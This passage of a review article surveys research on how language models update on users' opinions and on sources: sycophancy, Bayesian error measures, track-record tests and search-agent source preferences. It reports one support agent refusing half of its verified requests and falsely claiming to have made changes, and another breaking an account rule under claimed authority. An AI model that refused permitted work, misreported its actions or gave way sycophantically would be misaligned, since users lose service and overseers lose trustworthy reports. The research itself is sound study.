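| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question, even when Gemma had been 70% confident in the other answer. In these cases the prompt contained only the adviser's answer, so Gemma may have favored whichever option the prompt named, as the small models did in the dog experiment.

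In ordinary conversations, the model can see its first answer. This inflates its confidence in that answer, which partly offsets its overreaction to opposing advice. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. A test that used only visible answers would have made the model look slightly stubborn and hidden its overreaction to the advice. When the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, updates after opposing advice were still 2.0 times too large.

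GPT-4o showed both effects. The reasoning model o1-preview also kept its answer more often when the answer was visible, but its token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers couldn't compare its updates with the ideal ones. All of these models came out before mid-2025, and the exact ratios are unlikely to hold for current models.

### The model's own probabilities as a standard

A user's accuracy is rarely given, and many of the questions users ask have no agreed answer. Atwell and colleagues avoid both problems with BASIL, which compares a model's answer with the one implied by the model's own probabilities.

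Suppose a model reads the first half of a negotiation and puts the chance of a deal at 40%. The researchers also ask how likely a certain event, such as a late concession by the seller, would be if a deal were coming and if it weren't. In general, for an outcome X and evidence E, the model's answer after learning of E should be

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

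If the model answers 60% and 30%, its new probability for a deal should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) = 57%. Its Bayesian error is the difference between this figure and the probability it states, and can be calculated without knowing whether the negotiation succeeded.

The researchers then ask for the posterior in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a third party known only by a common first name, and with the user's own opinion ("I believe"). They measure sycophancy as the extra shift in log-odds when the opinion is the user's instead of the third party's:

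user effect = log-odds(after user's opinion) − log-odds(after third party's opinion)

They applied this to predictions about conversations, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures. The last two columns of the table give the typical size of the Bayesian error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Model | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | Error without an opinion | Error with the user's opinion |
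|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 31 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 29 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 45 | 42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 27 | 27 |

Every model shifted more when an opinion came from the user than when it came from a named stranger, but the size of the difference varied widely. The extra shift would take Llama 3.2 1B from 50% to 76%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 50% to 52%. The small Llama models almost ignored the stranger but shifted a lot for the user, which is hard to defend. In GPT-4o-mini, the shift caused by the stranger's opinion was about four times the extra shift when the opinion came from the user instead. An experiment without the stranger would have counted the whole shift toward the user's opinion as sycophancy.

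A user's opinion made some models' errors larger and others' smaller. Atwell and colleagues explain this by whether the model was already updating too little or too much. If it was updating too little, the user's opinion can happen to move it closer to the right answer, but if it was updating too much, the opinion moves it further away. The second result is guaranteed, though, because that group contains only cases in which the model was above its Bayesian answer and then moved up further. The errors without a user's opinion are perhaps more informative. They were 20 to 45 points, and adding the opinion changed them by at most 6, so most of the incoherence in these models isn't sycophancy.

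The standard is also flawed, because the Bayesian answer takes account only of E, and the user's opinion is evidence too. A model that gives the opinion a small, sensible weight will seem to move away from its own Bayesian answer. The researchers could fix this by also asking the model how likely the user would be to hold this opinion if X were true and if it were false, as Sanna and colleagues asked people about their prosecutors.

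### Sycophancy as a form of updating

If models changed their answers only to win the user's approval, a claim from someone else should have little effect on them. Shapira and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took hard exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that Llama 3.3 70B rated most plausible. The sentence came either with the question or in a later message that began "Are you sure?". The models could reply only with a letter.

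Sources that seemed credible, such as a professor or a standard textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The models also followed an independent source more often when the prompt described it as right 90% of the time than when the prompt described it as right 50% or 20% of the time. The older GPT-5.4 had hardly distinguished between the same three figures in Ravikiran and Vohra's test. When the user backed one wrong option and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source, often by a large margin.

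An answer from a lookup tool was particularly persuasive. Most models were almost as likely to follow it when the user only said that the tool had returned it. A user can invent or misremember such a result, so the user's report deserves less weight than the tool's own output. These models respond to how good the evidence sounds, but they don't seem to give it much less weight when it reaches them secondhand.

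The researchers also varied who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's mistaken belief changed the answers about equally often in both cases. The models might have ignored the information about the audience, so the researchers tested whether they could act on it. They gave the models a separate choice between a fixed number of points and a different number that they would receive only if the user saw the reply. In two of the four versions, the second number was larger, so the best choice depended on the audience.

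This is good evidence against the idea that these models tell users what they want to hear while judging the answer to be false. It is weaker evidence about how the habit arose, because if training rewarded agreement with users, a model could have learned to give their claims too much weight everywhere, even when no user is watching. Telling the models that only correctness counted may also have reduced approval-seeking in both conditions.

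In this comparison, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and on those the user or source suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 would look far better on a sycophancy test. But Opus 5 also adopted the suggestions of credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

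Neither pattern is good. Sonnet 5 gives way much too often when a user merely says "I think", but its odds of giving way are about 14 times as high when a better source contradicts it. For Opus 5, they are only 1.4 times as high. Some of the difference between the models may come from confidence, because a model that is surer of its answers should change them less often, whoever contradicts it. But confidence can't fully justify Opus 5's behavior, because its first answers were wrong on half of these questions. Deference to users and deference to better sources were also linked within single models, where instructions against sycophancy lowered both. The same link appeared in an experiment that disabled a small set of weights in two open models.

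### What is left of the user effect

Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when it came from a neutral third party, such as a friend the user had asked. BASIL's results point the same way, although only slightly in its two commercial models. So attributing a claim to the user does seem in itself to make models more likely to follow it.

It may be partly reasonable for a model to give the user's opinion more weight than a friend's opinion that the user reports. The user may have misreported what the friend thinks, and someone who asks a question has often thought about it or has context that they left out of the prompt. With an exam question, however, the prompt contains everything relevant, and there is little reason to think that the user knows more than the friend.

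A simple test would put both speakers in the same position. For example, two people could write directly to the model in a group chat, with only one of them as its user. If the model still favoured its user, neither hearsay nor missing context could explain the preference.

The argument that sycophancy is a form of updating also applies only to factual claims. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that excessive praise for a user's work, or excessive agreement with their moral views, depends on the same internal components. A model's praise for a bad poem, for example, may well have more to do with approval than with evidence.

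### Right users and wrong users

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, and kept only questions to which a model gave the same answer four times. A simulated user then pushed the model towards the right answer if it had been wrong, or towards a fixed wrong answer if it had been right. The wording was the same in both cases, except that cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

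To separate the two things a concession rate mixes together, they borrowed a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives in to a user who is wrong. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to concede: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

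The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that gives in equally often to both kinds of user has a d′ of 0, however often that is. A negative c means that the model tends to give in, and a positive c means that it tends not to.

When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 61% of users who were right and 7% of those who were wrong. These rates correspond to z values of 0.28 and −1.48, so d′ = 0.28 + 1.48 = 1.76 and c = −½ × (0.28 − 1.48) = 0.60. Ministral 3 14B gave in to 90% of users who were right and 75% of those who were wrong, for a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.0. Ministral would score higher on a test that measured only how often models accept corrections, although it is much worse at telling a correction from a mistake.

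The table compares plain disagreement ("That's wrong") with a citation, in which the user names a textbook but doesn't report what it says. The models couldn't look the book up. The d′ values include a small correction for rates near 0% and 100%.

| Model | Disagreement: gives in to wrong / right users | d′ | Citation: gives in to wrong / right users | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 |
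| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | 96% / 98% | – |

Llama changed its answers so often when challenged that its discrimination can't be estimated reliably. The challenges caused these changes, since Llama changed only 4% of its right answers when the user asked it to double-check.

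Citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede. By Basta and colleagues' standard, this is a fault, because a model should give no weight to a reference it can't check. Under Bayes' rule, though, a citation can justify a somewhat larger update, because people who can name a relevant textbook are probably right more often than people who just disagree.

The fall in the models' ability to discriminate between right and wrong users, which was clear in DeepSeek and the three Ministral models, is harder to justify. If a citation were simply extra evidence, it should have made the models readier to concede to right and wrong users alike, leaving d′ roughly unchanged. A model that recognised the real textbooks could even have used them to identify the users who were right. Yet DeepSeek gave in to 97% of wrong users who cited an invented book.

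Stronger wording had little effect. Models conceded hardly more often to a user who claimed to be a recognised authority than to one who said "I work in this field", and both GPT-6 models conceded less often to the more forceful statements. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness, the model was most likely to concede at the first challenge. This fits the climate report's finding that most changes came at the first mild objection.

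### Where the discrimination comes from

The users' messages contained no arguments, so apart from the textbooks, nothing in them distinguished right users from wrong ones. The models could tell them apart only by using their own information about the question. A model could reassess the proposed answer and find that it fits better, or it could concede more often when its confidence is low, since a well-calibrated model is less confident in its wrong answers. Both are good reasons to update, but they mean that d′ measures a model's knowledge of the subject as well as its treatment of users.

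A model's right and wrong answers come from different questions, which makes comparisons between models harder. GPT-6 Luna had 1,306 stable right answers and only 148 stable wrong ones, and most of the right ones were probably to questions it found easy. Ministral 3 8B had 644 right and 638 wrong, so its right answers were probably less secure on average. Some of GPT-6 Luna's better discrimination could therefore come from a wider gap in difficulty between its two sets. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that the sets may differ in difficulty. They couldn't group the questions by the models' stated confidence, because that confidence was mostly between 83 and 99 even for wrong answers.

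Whether a model concedes too readily also depends on how often the people who contradict it are right. About 90% of GPT-6 Luna's stable answers were correct. Suppose users who claim expertise contradict 100 of these answers, regardless of whether they are right, and always propose the correct answer when the model is wrong. At the rates above, GPT-6 Luna would lose about six of its 90 right answers and correct about six of its ten wrong ones, for no net gain. If users were more selective, so that half of the 100 answers they contradicted were wrong, it would lose about three right answers and correct about 30 wrong ones.

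How readily a model should concede therefore depends on whether the user is an expert checking a draft or a stranger who disputes everything, which the model cannot know from a single message. Being better at telling correct objections from incorrect ones helps with both users.

### Pressure to break a rule

Basta and colleagues also tested the models as customer-support agents. The prompt allowed an agent to change an account's email address only if a system note confirmed the user's identity. Users without valid verification asked for the change and applied similar pressure, such as claimed authority, citations and repetition.

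Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, never changed the address in any of their 960 conversations without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. Llama had given up almost every right answer to exam questions under pressure, so its concessions there did not predict its behavior here. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 3 8B rarely broke it but refused half of the verified requests, and in 20% of them it told the user that it had changed the address when it hadn't.

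The agents most likely did well because the prompt described the system note as authoritative, so they didn't have to estimate how reliable the user was. On the exam questions, the prompt gave no information about the user's reliability. The agents also faced only one kind of request, with a clear rule and a clear signal, and may do worse when a policy requires judgement.

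## Experiments that compare what a model recognises with what it uses

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' updates hardly follow the reliability of real news sites, partly because the models misjudge the sites and partly because they don't fully use their own judgements. Experiments from September and October 2026 separate these two causes more clearly. Most of the capable models tested could almost always identify the more reliable of two sources. Some of these models never used that knowledge when choosing which source to believe, while GPT-6 Sol always did. Models also adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Researchers have started to look for the causes inside the networks, mostly in models with about 8 billion parameters.

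### Swapping two track records

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, a trusted record shows which of two cabinets held a reference binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about where it is. The one who says "upper cabinet" was right in 7 of 8 verified earlier cases, and the one who says "lower cabinet" in 4 of 8.

The researchers asked which observer had the better record, and in a separate prompt which cabinet the evidence supported for 14:00. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The measure is

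history-swap effect = P("lower" | its observer has 7 of 8) − P("lower" | its observer has 4 of 8)

where P is the share of scenarios in which the model chose that answer. A model that chose "lower" in 90% of scenarios when its observer had the better record, and in 30% when its observer had the worse one, would have an effect of 60 points.

The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All effects are in percentage points, and the last three columns come from variations described below.

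| Model | Names the better observer | History swap | Independent record | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 26.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
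| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

Every model in the table could compare the records, but the swap changed all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. The effects stayed almost the same when Zhang and colleagues counted only scenarios in which the model had named the better observer both times. So the weak effects can't be explained by these models failing to notice the records. GPT-5.4's low figure also fits the results of a test by Ravikiran and Vohra, in which the model followed sources described as 20% and 90% reliable almost equally often.

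Some of the models understood the observers' records less well than the 99% figure suggests. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B always gave some other answer instead of saying so. In a follow-up test, it recovered both exact counts of correct reports 54.5% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B did 36.2% of the time. Adding the exact counts to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points, so it may have struggled partly because it had to extract the numbers from the story. Qwen3.8-27B's swap effect stayed at zero even with the counts in the prompt.

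The open models also answered without their reasoning mode, while the commercial models ran with their providers' settings. Some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could therefore come from reasoning. Reasoning can't explain the gap between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 unless their settings differed too.

### How large the effect should be

The earlier formula for track records gives an expected reliability of 80% for an observer who was right 7 times out of 8, and 50% for one who was right 4 times out of 8. If both cabinets were equally likely beforehand, the better observer's cabinet is four times as likely as the other. A model that always picks the likelier cabinet should change its choice whenever the records are swapped, which would be an effect of 100 points.

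But the cabinets may not be equally likely, because the 10:00 record shows where the binder started. If it started in the upper cabinet, and binders stay put for a few hours more than 80% of the time, "upper" is still the better answer even when the more reliable observer says "lower". The observers' evidence in these prompts was also incomplete. A photograph might show only part of the binder's tag, for example, and if there were a 30% chance that it showed a different binder, the 80% threshold would fall to 71%. A model that reasoned this way could know which observer was more reliable and still reasonably ignore the swap.

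Zhang and colleagues therefore treat these questions as having no single right answer. They didn't ask the models how likely the objects were to have moved, so we can't tell from their results how much of a weak effect comes from assumptions about this. Asking the same question without any observers, or giving a starting location that neither observer names, would help. Still, it would be surprising if GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol disagreed so much about how likely a binder is to have moved, so I expect most of the gap between them to come from how they use track records.

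### Copies, dates and the order of the text

The other columns of the table show that a model can use one kind of information well and another badly. The independence test starts with one messenger passing on one observer's record, then changes the prompt in three steps. First the messenger repeats the record, then a second messenger passes on the same record, and finally the second messenger passes on a different observer's record instead, which is the only step that adds evidence.

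GPT-5.4, which hardly used the track records, did best here. The copies changed its choices by 2.7 and 1.3 points in the first two steps, and the independent record changed them by 75 points in the last. For Claude Opus 4.7, the changes were 17.3, 9.7 and 27 points, so the copies together had as much influence as the independent record. The copies moved GPT-6 Sol's choices 23 points in the opposite direction from the independent record, which is hard to justify.

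A model may also score low on one cue because it is using another. In a separate set of prompts, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. But those prompts also varied whether both observers had good records or both had poor ones. This alone changed the choices by 94 points, so independence could have little further effect.

In the time test, a report described the situation at either 08:00, before the trusted record, or 12:00, after it. The later report is more relevant to where the binder is at 14:00, so the time should have a large effect on the model's choices. The researchers separately varied whether the reports or the trusted record came first in the prompt, which should make no difference because every event had a stated time. A negative number in the last column means the model favoured whatever it read last. The order changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices almost as much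 as the time did. InternVL3.5-14B, which isn't in the table, favoured what it read first by 39.4 points.

An average near zero can hide a larger effect. GPT-5.4's order effect was 1.7 points for the 08:00 reports and 26 points for the 12:00 reports.

These differences mostly disappeared when a trusted record gave the binder's location at 14:00. All the models in the table then answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they could follow the stories. They differed in how they weighed inconclusive evidence.

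### A weight and a push

Kawada and Kellis describe a model's response to a proposed answer with a formula that they call the evidence-integration law:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + push

The log-odds compare the proposed answer with a rival, such as the correct answer. The weight w measures how much the model keeps of its earlier view. The push measures how strongly the message favours the proposed answer. For a Bayesian reader, w is 1, and the push depends only on how reliable the source is and which mistakes it typically makes.

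To estimate w, the researchers measured a model's probabilities for many possible answers before showing it any of them. They then showed the model each answer and measured the probabilities again. If a proposed answer starts one unit of log-odds higher than another, it should also end one unit higher. In nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models doing arithmetic, it ended only 0.20 to 0.65 units higher.

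A low weight matters most for implausible answers. In the earlier example, 4 × 28 + 15, the correct answer is 127. Suppose a model gives 127 a probability of 80%, 137 10% and 138 0.1%, and that a calculator's report adds a push of 3 towards whichever number it names.

| Reported answer | Odds against 127 before | After the report, w = 1 | After the report, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 to 8 | 2.5 to 1 | 8.7 to 1 |
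| 138 | 1 to 800 | 1 to 40 | 1.4 to 1 |

The model would reject 138 by a wide margin with the correct weight, but with a weight of 0.4 it would narrowly prefer 138 to its own answer, even though the calculator's report is no stronger.

The weight w that a model gave its earlier preference between answers also depended on the source of the proposed answer. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did, and all nine models had a lower weight for the tool. Gemma-4-E4B kept none of its earlier preference after a tool's report. A Bayesian reader would shift more towards an answer from a reliable tool but would keep w at 1.

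The push was between 7 and 36 units of log-odds, depending on the model. Some of this is reasonable for a question with many possible wrong answers. A report from a tool that is right 95% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 1,000 numbers justifies a push of about 10. To justify a push of 36, the tool would have to be wrong less than once in four trillion reports. Token probabilities can be extreme, so the highest figures may exaggerate how firmly the models would hold these answers.

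Kawada and Kellis break the push down further into three parts. The first depends on how the source is presented. The models adopted a wrong answer less often after "I believe the answer is" than after "my calculator showed", typically by 18 percentage points. The second depends on how well the model can solve the problem by itself. The third is the result of the model's own check of the answer, multiplied by a gain that measures how much the check affects the decision, so a model with a gain of zero could detect every error and still adopt every wrong answer.

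The law also predicts that the order of messages matters. Suppose a model with no initial preference reads two equally good messages, each worth a push of 3, and the first supports A while the second supports B. With w = 1, they cancel. With w = 0.4, the first message moves the log-odds of A to 3, and the second moves them to 0.4 × 3 − 3 = −1.8, which gives B a probability of 86%. Later messages did carry more weight in the arithmetic experiments. Zhang and colleagues' larger Qwen models showed the same tendency, but InternVL3.5-14B showed the opposite, so the prediction doesn't hold for every model and kind of text.

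The low weights seem to conflict with the nearly constant shift that Guo and colleagues found, which implies a weight close to 1 (their estimates were between 0.9 and 1.1). Guo and colleagues had models reason at length before answering multiple-choice questions, and counted final answers instead of reading token probabilities. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Kawada and Kellis's own estimates also vary by task. Llama-3.3-70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles, so a single weight doesn't describe a model across tasks.

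### Why one source can help a weak model and harm a strong one

A source helps a model when the answers it corrects outnumber the answers it spoils. If the source is right with probability r,

accuracy with the source = r × (accuracy after a right report) + (1 − r) × (accuracy after a wrong report)

Suppose a weak model solves 10% of problems alone, 90% after a correct report from a source and 5% after a wrong one. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise its accuracy from 10% to 73%. Now suppose a strong model solves 90% alone, 98% after a correct report and 30% after a wrong one. The same source would lower its accuracy from 90% to 84%, because the model makes few errors that a correct report could fix, and wrong reports lead it to miss many problems it would have solved alone.

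Setting the accuracy with and without the source equal gives the reliability at which the source starts to help:

break-even reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong report) / (accuracy after a right report − accuracy after a wrong report)

This is 6% for the weak model and 88% for the strong one. A Bayesian reader who knew how reliable the source was would never lose accuracy on average by seeing its reports, because they could keep their own answer whenever it was more likely to be right. The strong model loses accuracy because it gives up good answers too easily.

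The same thing happens within a single model as questions get easier. Kawada and Kellis showed models answers that were off by one. On problems the models almost never solved alone, seeing such an answer raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it put them close to the right number. On easier problems, it cut accuracy from 76% to 22% in one group and from 100% to 41% in another. In eight of the nine models, the break-even reliability ranged from below zero to at least 95%, depending on the problem's difficulty.

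For a source that was right 80% of the time, always showing its report lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with showing it only where it helped, while never showing it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. The smaller loss from always showing it isn't a good argument for withholding sources.

Models were most easily persuaded of mistakes they already tended to make. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone proposed it, but adopted similar wrong answers only 6% of the time. This pattern is not a fault in itself, because a Bayesian reader would also be more easily persuaded of an answer it already found plausible. But a test that uses random errors can make a model look safer than it is, particularly if the model's sources in real use are other models that make the same mistakes.

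### Answers that models reject and then adopt

Kawada and Kellis tested separately how models check a proposed solution and how they use it. They gave twelve models logic puzzles in which every variable is true or false and the values must satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. They showed each model 2,287 proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. In one prompt, the model had to judge the proposed solution and had space to work through it. In another, it had to solve the puzzle itself, with the same proposed solution included in the prompt.

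Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the bad solutions, although it had rejected every one. Most puzzles had several valid solutions, but the models almost never produced one of their own.

All of the solutions in this check were invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. Most models probably did not do this, because eleven of them scored between 67% and 100% on a separate test of single conditions, some satisfied and some not, where chance is 50%.

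A more serious doubt is whether the models had the result of the check when they answered. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. They apparently needed to write out their working to detect the errors, and a model that goes straight to an answer doesn't do this. If so, the model skipped a check that could have found the error, rather than ignoring an error it had already detected.

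Results from physics and molecular biology support this reading. In these tasks, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer briefly, 45% when it worked for a short time and 21% when it worked for longest. Rejected answers also lost some of their influence in the task that was easiest to check, which involved comparing two DNA strands letter by letter. Still, in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, the model adopted more than 80% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

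Asking a model whether a claim is false is therefore a poor test of whether it will repeat the claim. The history swap is better evidence that a model has information it doesn't use, because comparing 7 of 8 with 4 of 8 doesn't require long reasoning. Even the models that had to reply with a single letter could make that comparison.

### Following a proposed answer through the network

A language model processes its prompt in layers, each of which updates the internal activity at every token. Kawada and Kellis copied activity from one run of a model into another to trace how a proposed number reaches the answer. If copying the activity at a certain token and layer changes the answer, that activity matters to the decision.

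In Llama-3.1-8B, activity at the proposed number controlled the answer in the early layers, and activity at the position where the answer would appear took over about 79% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B, this switch happened at 81%. Blocking later tokens from attending to the proposed number in a band of layers in the second half of the network removed between 39% and 71% of the number's influence in seven models.

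The models weren't just copying any number in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave a number 86% of the time when it was proposed as the answer to the problem, but only 33% of the time when the same number appeared in the same place as the answer to an unrelated problem. Proposing a number also strengthened it far more than it weakened the correct answer, so the correct answer was still available inside the network but ranked below the proposed one.

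The researchers then looked for signs that the models check proposed numbers. One quick check of a sum or product is whether its last digit is right, as it is for 137 but not for 138 in the earlier example. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a proposed number passed this check, with 84% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 75% in Gemma-4-E4B. Strengthening this signal raised the share of proposed numbers that Gemma adopted from 37% to 53%, but made practically no difference in Llama at any layer.

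So Llama's network contained information about the last digit, but this information didn't seem to affect the answer. The evidence is somewhat limited, because a network can hold the same information in several forms, and the researchers may have altered one that the answer doesn't depend on. Checking the last digit is also only a small part of checking a calculation.

Llama's assessment of the proposed number did not show what caused its answer. It labelled the number correct in 58 of 60 cases before answering, but in 29 after answering. When the researchers altered its internal activity so that it adopted none of the numbers, it afterwards labelled all 60 incorrect. Likewise, when a model explains why it trusted a source, it may be producing an explanation to fit the answer it has already given.

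*Brand-as-Memory* reports that models that process images encode judgements about the credibility of news brands in identifiable parts of the network, and that these judgements affect their answers. The study covers only eight outlets, most of them English-language.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models have separate mechanisms for giving in to users and for accepting good corrections. They collected 512 examples each from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in which the model gave up a right answer because the user doubted it or suggested another. For every eligible weight, they estimated how much less likely these responses would become if the weight were zero. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect to zero, about one in ten million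 of each model's weights.

Both models then gave in to users less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. Their reading comprehension, factual knowledge and coding hardly changed. They could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use what they read.

But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these sources were right and the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't used any such examples to choose the weights. The models corrected their mistakes less often both when the source named the right answer and when it only cast doubt on the wrong one, so the weights must do more than copy a named option into the answer.

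The researchers chose 1,000 weights again, this time using only examples with credible sources and no user opinions. About a third matched the original selection, whereas two random sets of 1,000 from billions would share almost none. But repeating the original selection with different sycophancy examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and deference to credible sources seem to share only some of the weights they depend on. It may be possible to weaken one without the other, although this experiment didn't do so. The experiment also covered only two small models from 2024, and GPT-6 Sol uses track records very differently, which suggests that newer models may be organised differently.

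### Rewarding a network for following hints

Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network with two sources, and their experiment offers a possible explanation for trust in worthless sources. The network first learned 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. It also learned that a hint from the strong source should add 1 to the log-odds of the answer it names, and that a hint from the weak source should add nothing. By the formula for four options, these shifts are correct for sources that are right 48% and 25% of the time, respectively.

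The researchers then rewarded the network for giving the hinted answer, whichever source the hint came from, and, as is common in training language models, penalised it for moving far from its earlier behaviour. With a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.6, the best policy adds 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 to the log-odds of any hinted answer. If nothing else changed, the network would trust both sources more than their accuracy justifies, treating the weak one as if it were right 64% of the time and the strong one 83%.

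In practice something else did change. The training contained no questions without hints, yet the network's answers to those questions shifted too, because it uses the same weights for both. The final response to a hint is therefore

response = A + B − C

where A is the response before the rewards, B is what the rewards add when there is a hint, and C is what they add when there is none. If the rewards add 1.67 with a hint and 0.4 without one, a weak source with A = 0 ends up with a response of 1.27.

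The drift without hints may also explain why each language model in the dog experiment moved most on largely the same questions whether the source was the dog or the friend. In the tiny network, the responses to the two sources correlated at about 0.8 across questions, even though the researchers had given every question the same shifts and the same reward. The correlation fell to 0.32 after they removed the effect of the drift.

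If training had rewarded correct answers instead of hinted ones, following the weak source would not have increased the network's reward. Real training could resemble the harmful version if, for example, human raters prefer replies that agree with them, or if the hints in training questions are nearly always right, so that a model could learn to follow hints without learning to tell sources apart. A developer with access to earlier versions of a model could test this by measuring its response to a worthless source before and after each stage of training.

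## Observation of search agents and assistants at work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which sources the model saw. A search assistant writes its own query, so what the user reads depends on which pages the search engine returned, which of them the model selected, and how much those pages changed its answer. Someone who sees only the finished answer can't separate these steps. Studies of models at work find preferences like those in the controlled experiments, but most can't show how much of the pattern comes from the model.

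### Searching for products, hotels and papers

*Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026) tested 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers, such as a budget-friendly hotel in Madrid. For each request, the model wrote a query, received up to ten live search results and selected the ones worth showing to the user. It saw each result's title, web address and a short excerpt, but couldn't open the page.

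A model might select Booking.com's results more often only because they suit the requests better or appear higher in the list. To control for suitability, the researchers had another model, which couldn't see the source names, judge which of the user's requirements each result met. They then compared only results that met exactly the same requirements. To control for position, they rotated each list so that each result appeared once in every position.

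A source can also do well because it mostly competes with weak rivals. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rate chess players from their wins and losses. If a source has a rating of β and the average source has a rating of 0, its preference score is

score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

where ν reflects how often the model selects both results or neither. With β = 0.5 and ν = 1, the model would select only this source's result 41.9% of the time and only the average source's result 25.4% of the time, for a score of +16.5 percentage points.

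The main results cover the four most frequent sources for each kind of search, which gives 144 combinations of model and source. In 110 of them, the score was clearly above or below zero, with a median of +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for disfavoured ones. The models mostly agreed. All of them favoured the research archive arXiv, with scores from +16 to +34. Only Amazon and eBay were favoured by some models and disfavoured by another.

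The pattern differed between kinds of search. The table shows how many of the 20 most frequent sources a majority of models favoured or disfavoured. Its last column comes from a test described below.

| Search for | Favoured | Disfavoured | Effect of swapping source names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 14 | 3 | 8.8 to 21.4 |
| Products | 2 | 6 | 19.2 to 64.7 |
| Accommodation | 1 | 6 | 2.5 to 24.1 |

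Many of the disfavoured sources were sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. Avoiding them may be sensible, because a Reddit discussion can mention a product that meets every requirement, but the user can't buy it there. Preferences between similar sites are harder to explain this way. All 12 models favoured Walmart but only two favoured Target, and ten favoured Booking.com while six disfavoured Expedia.

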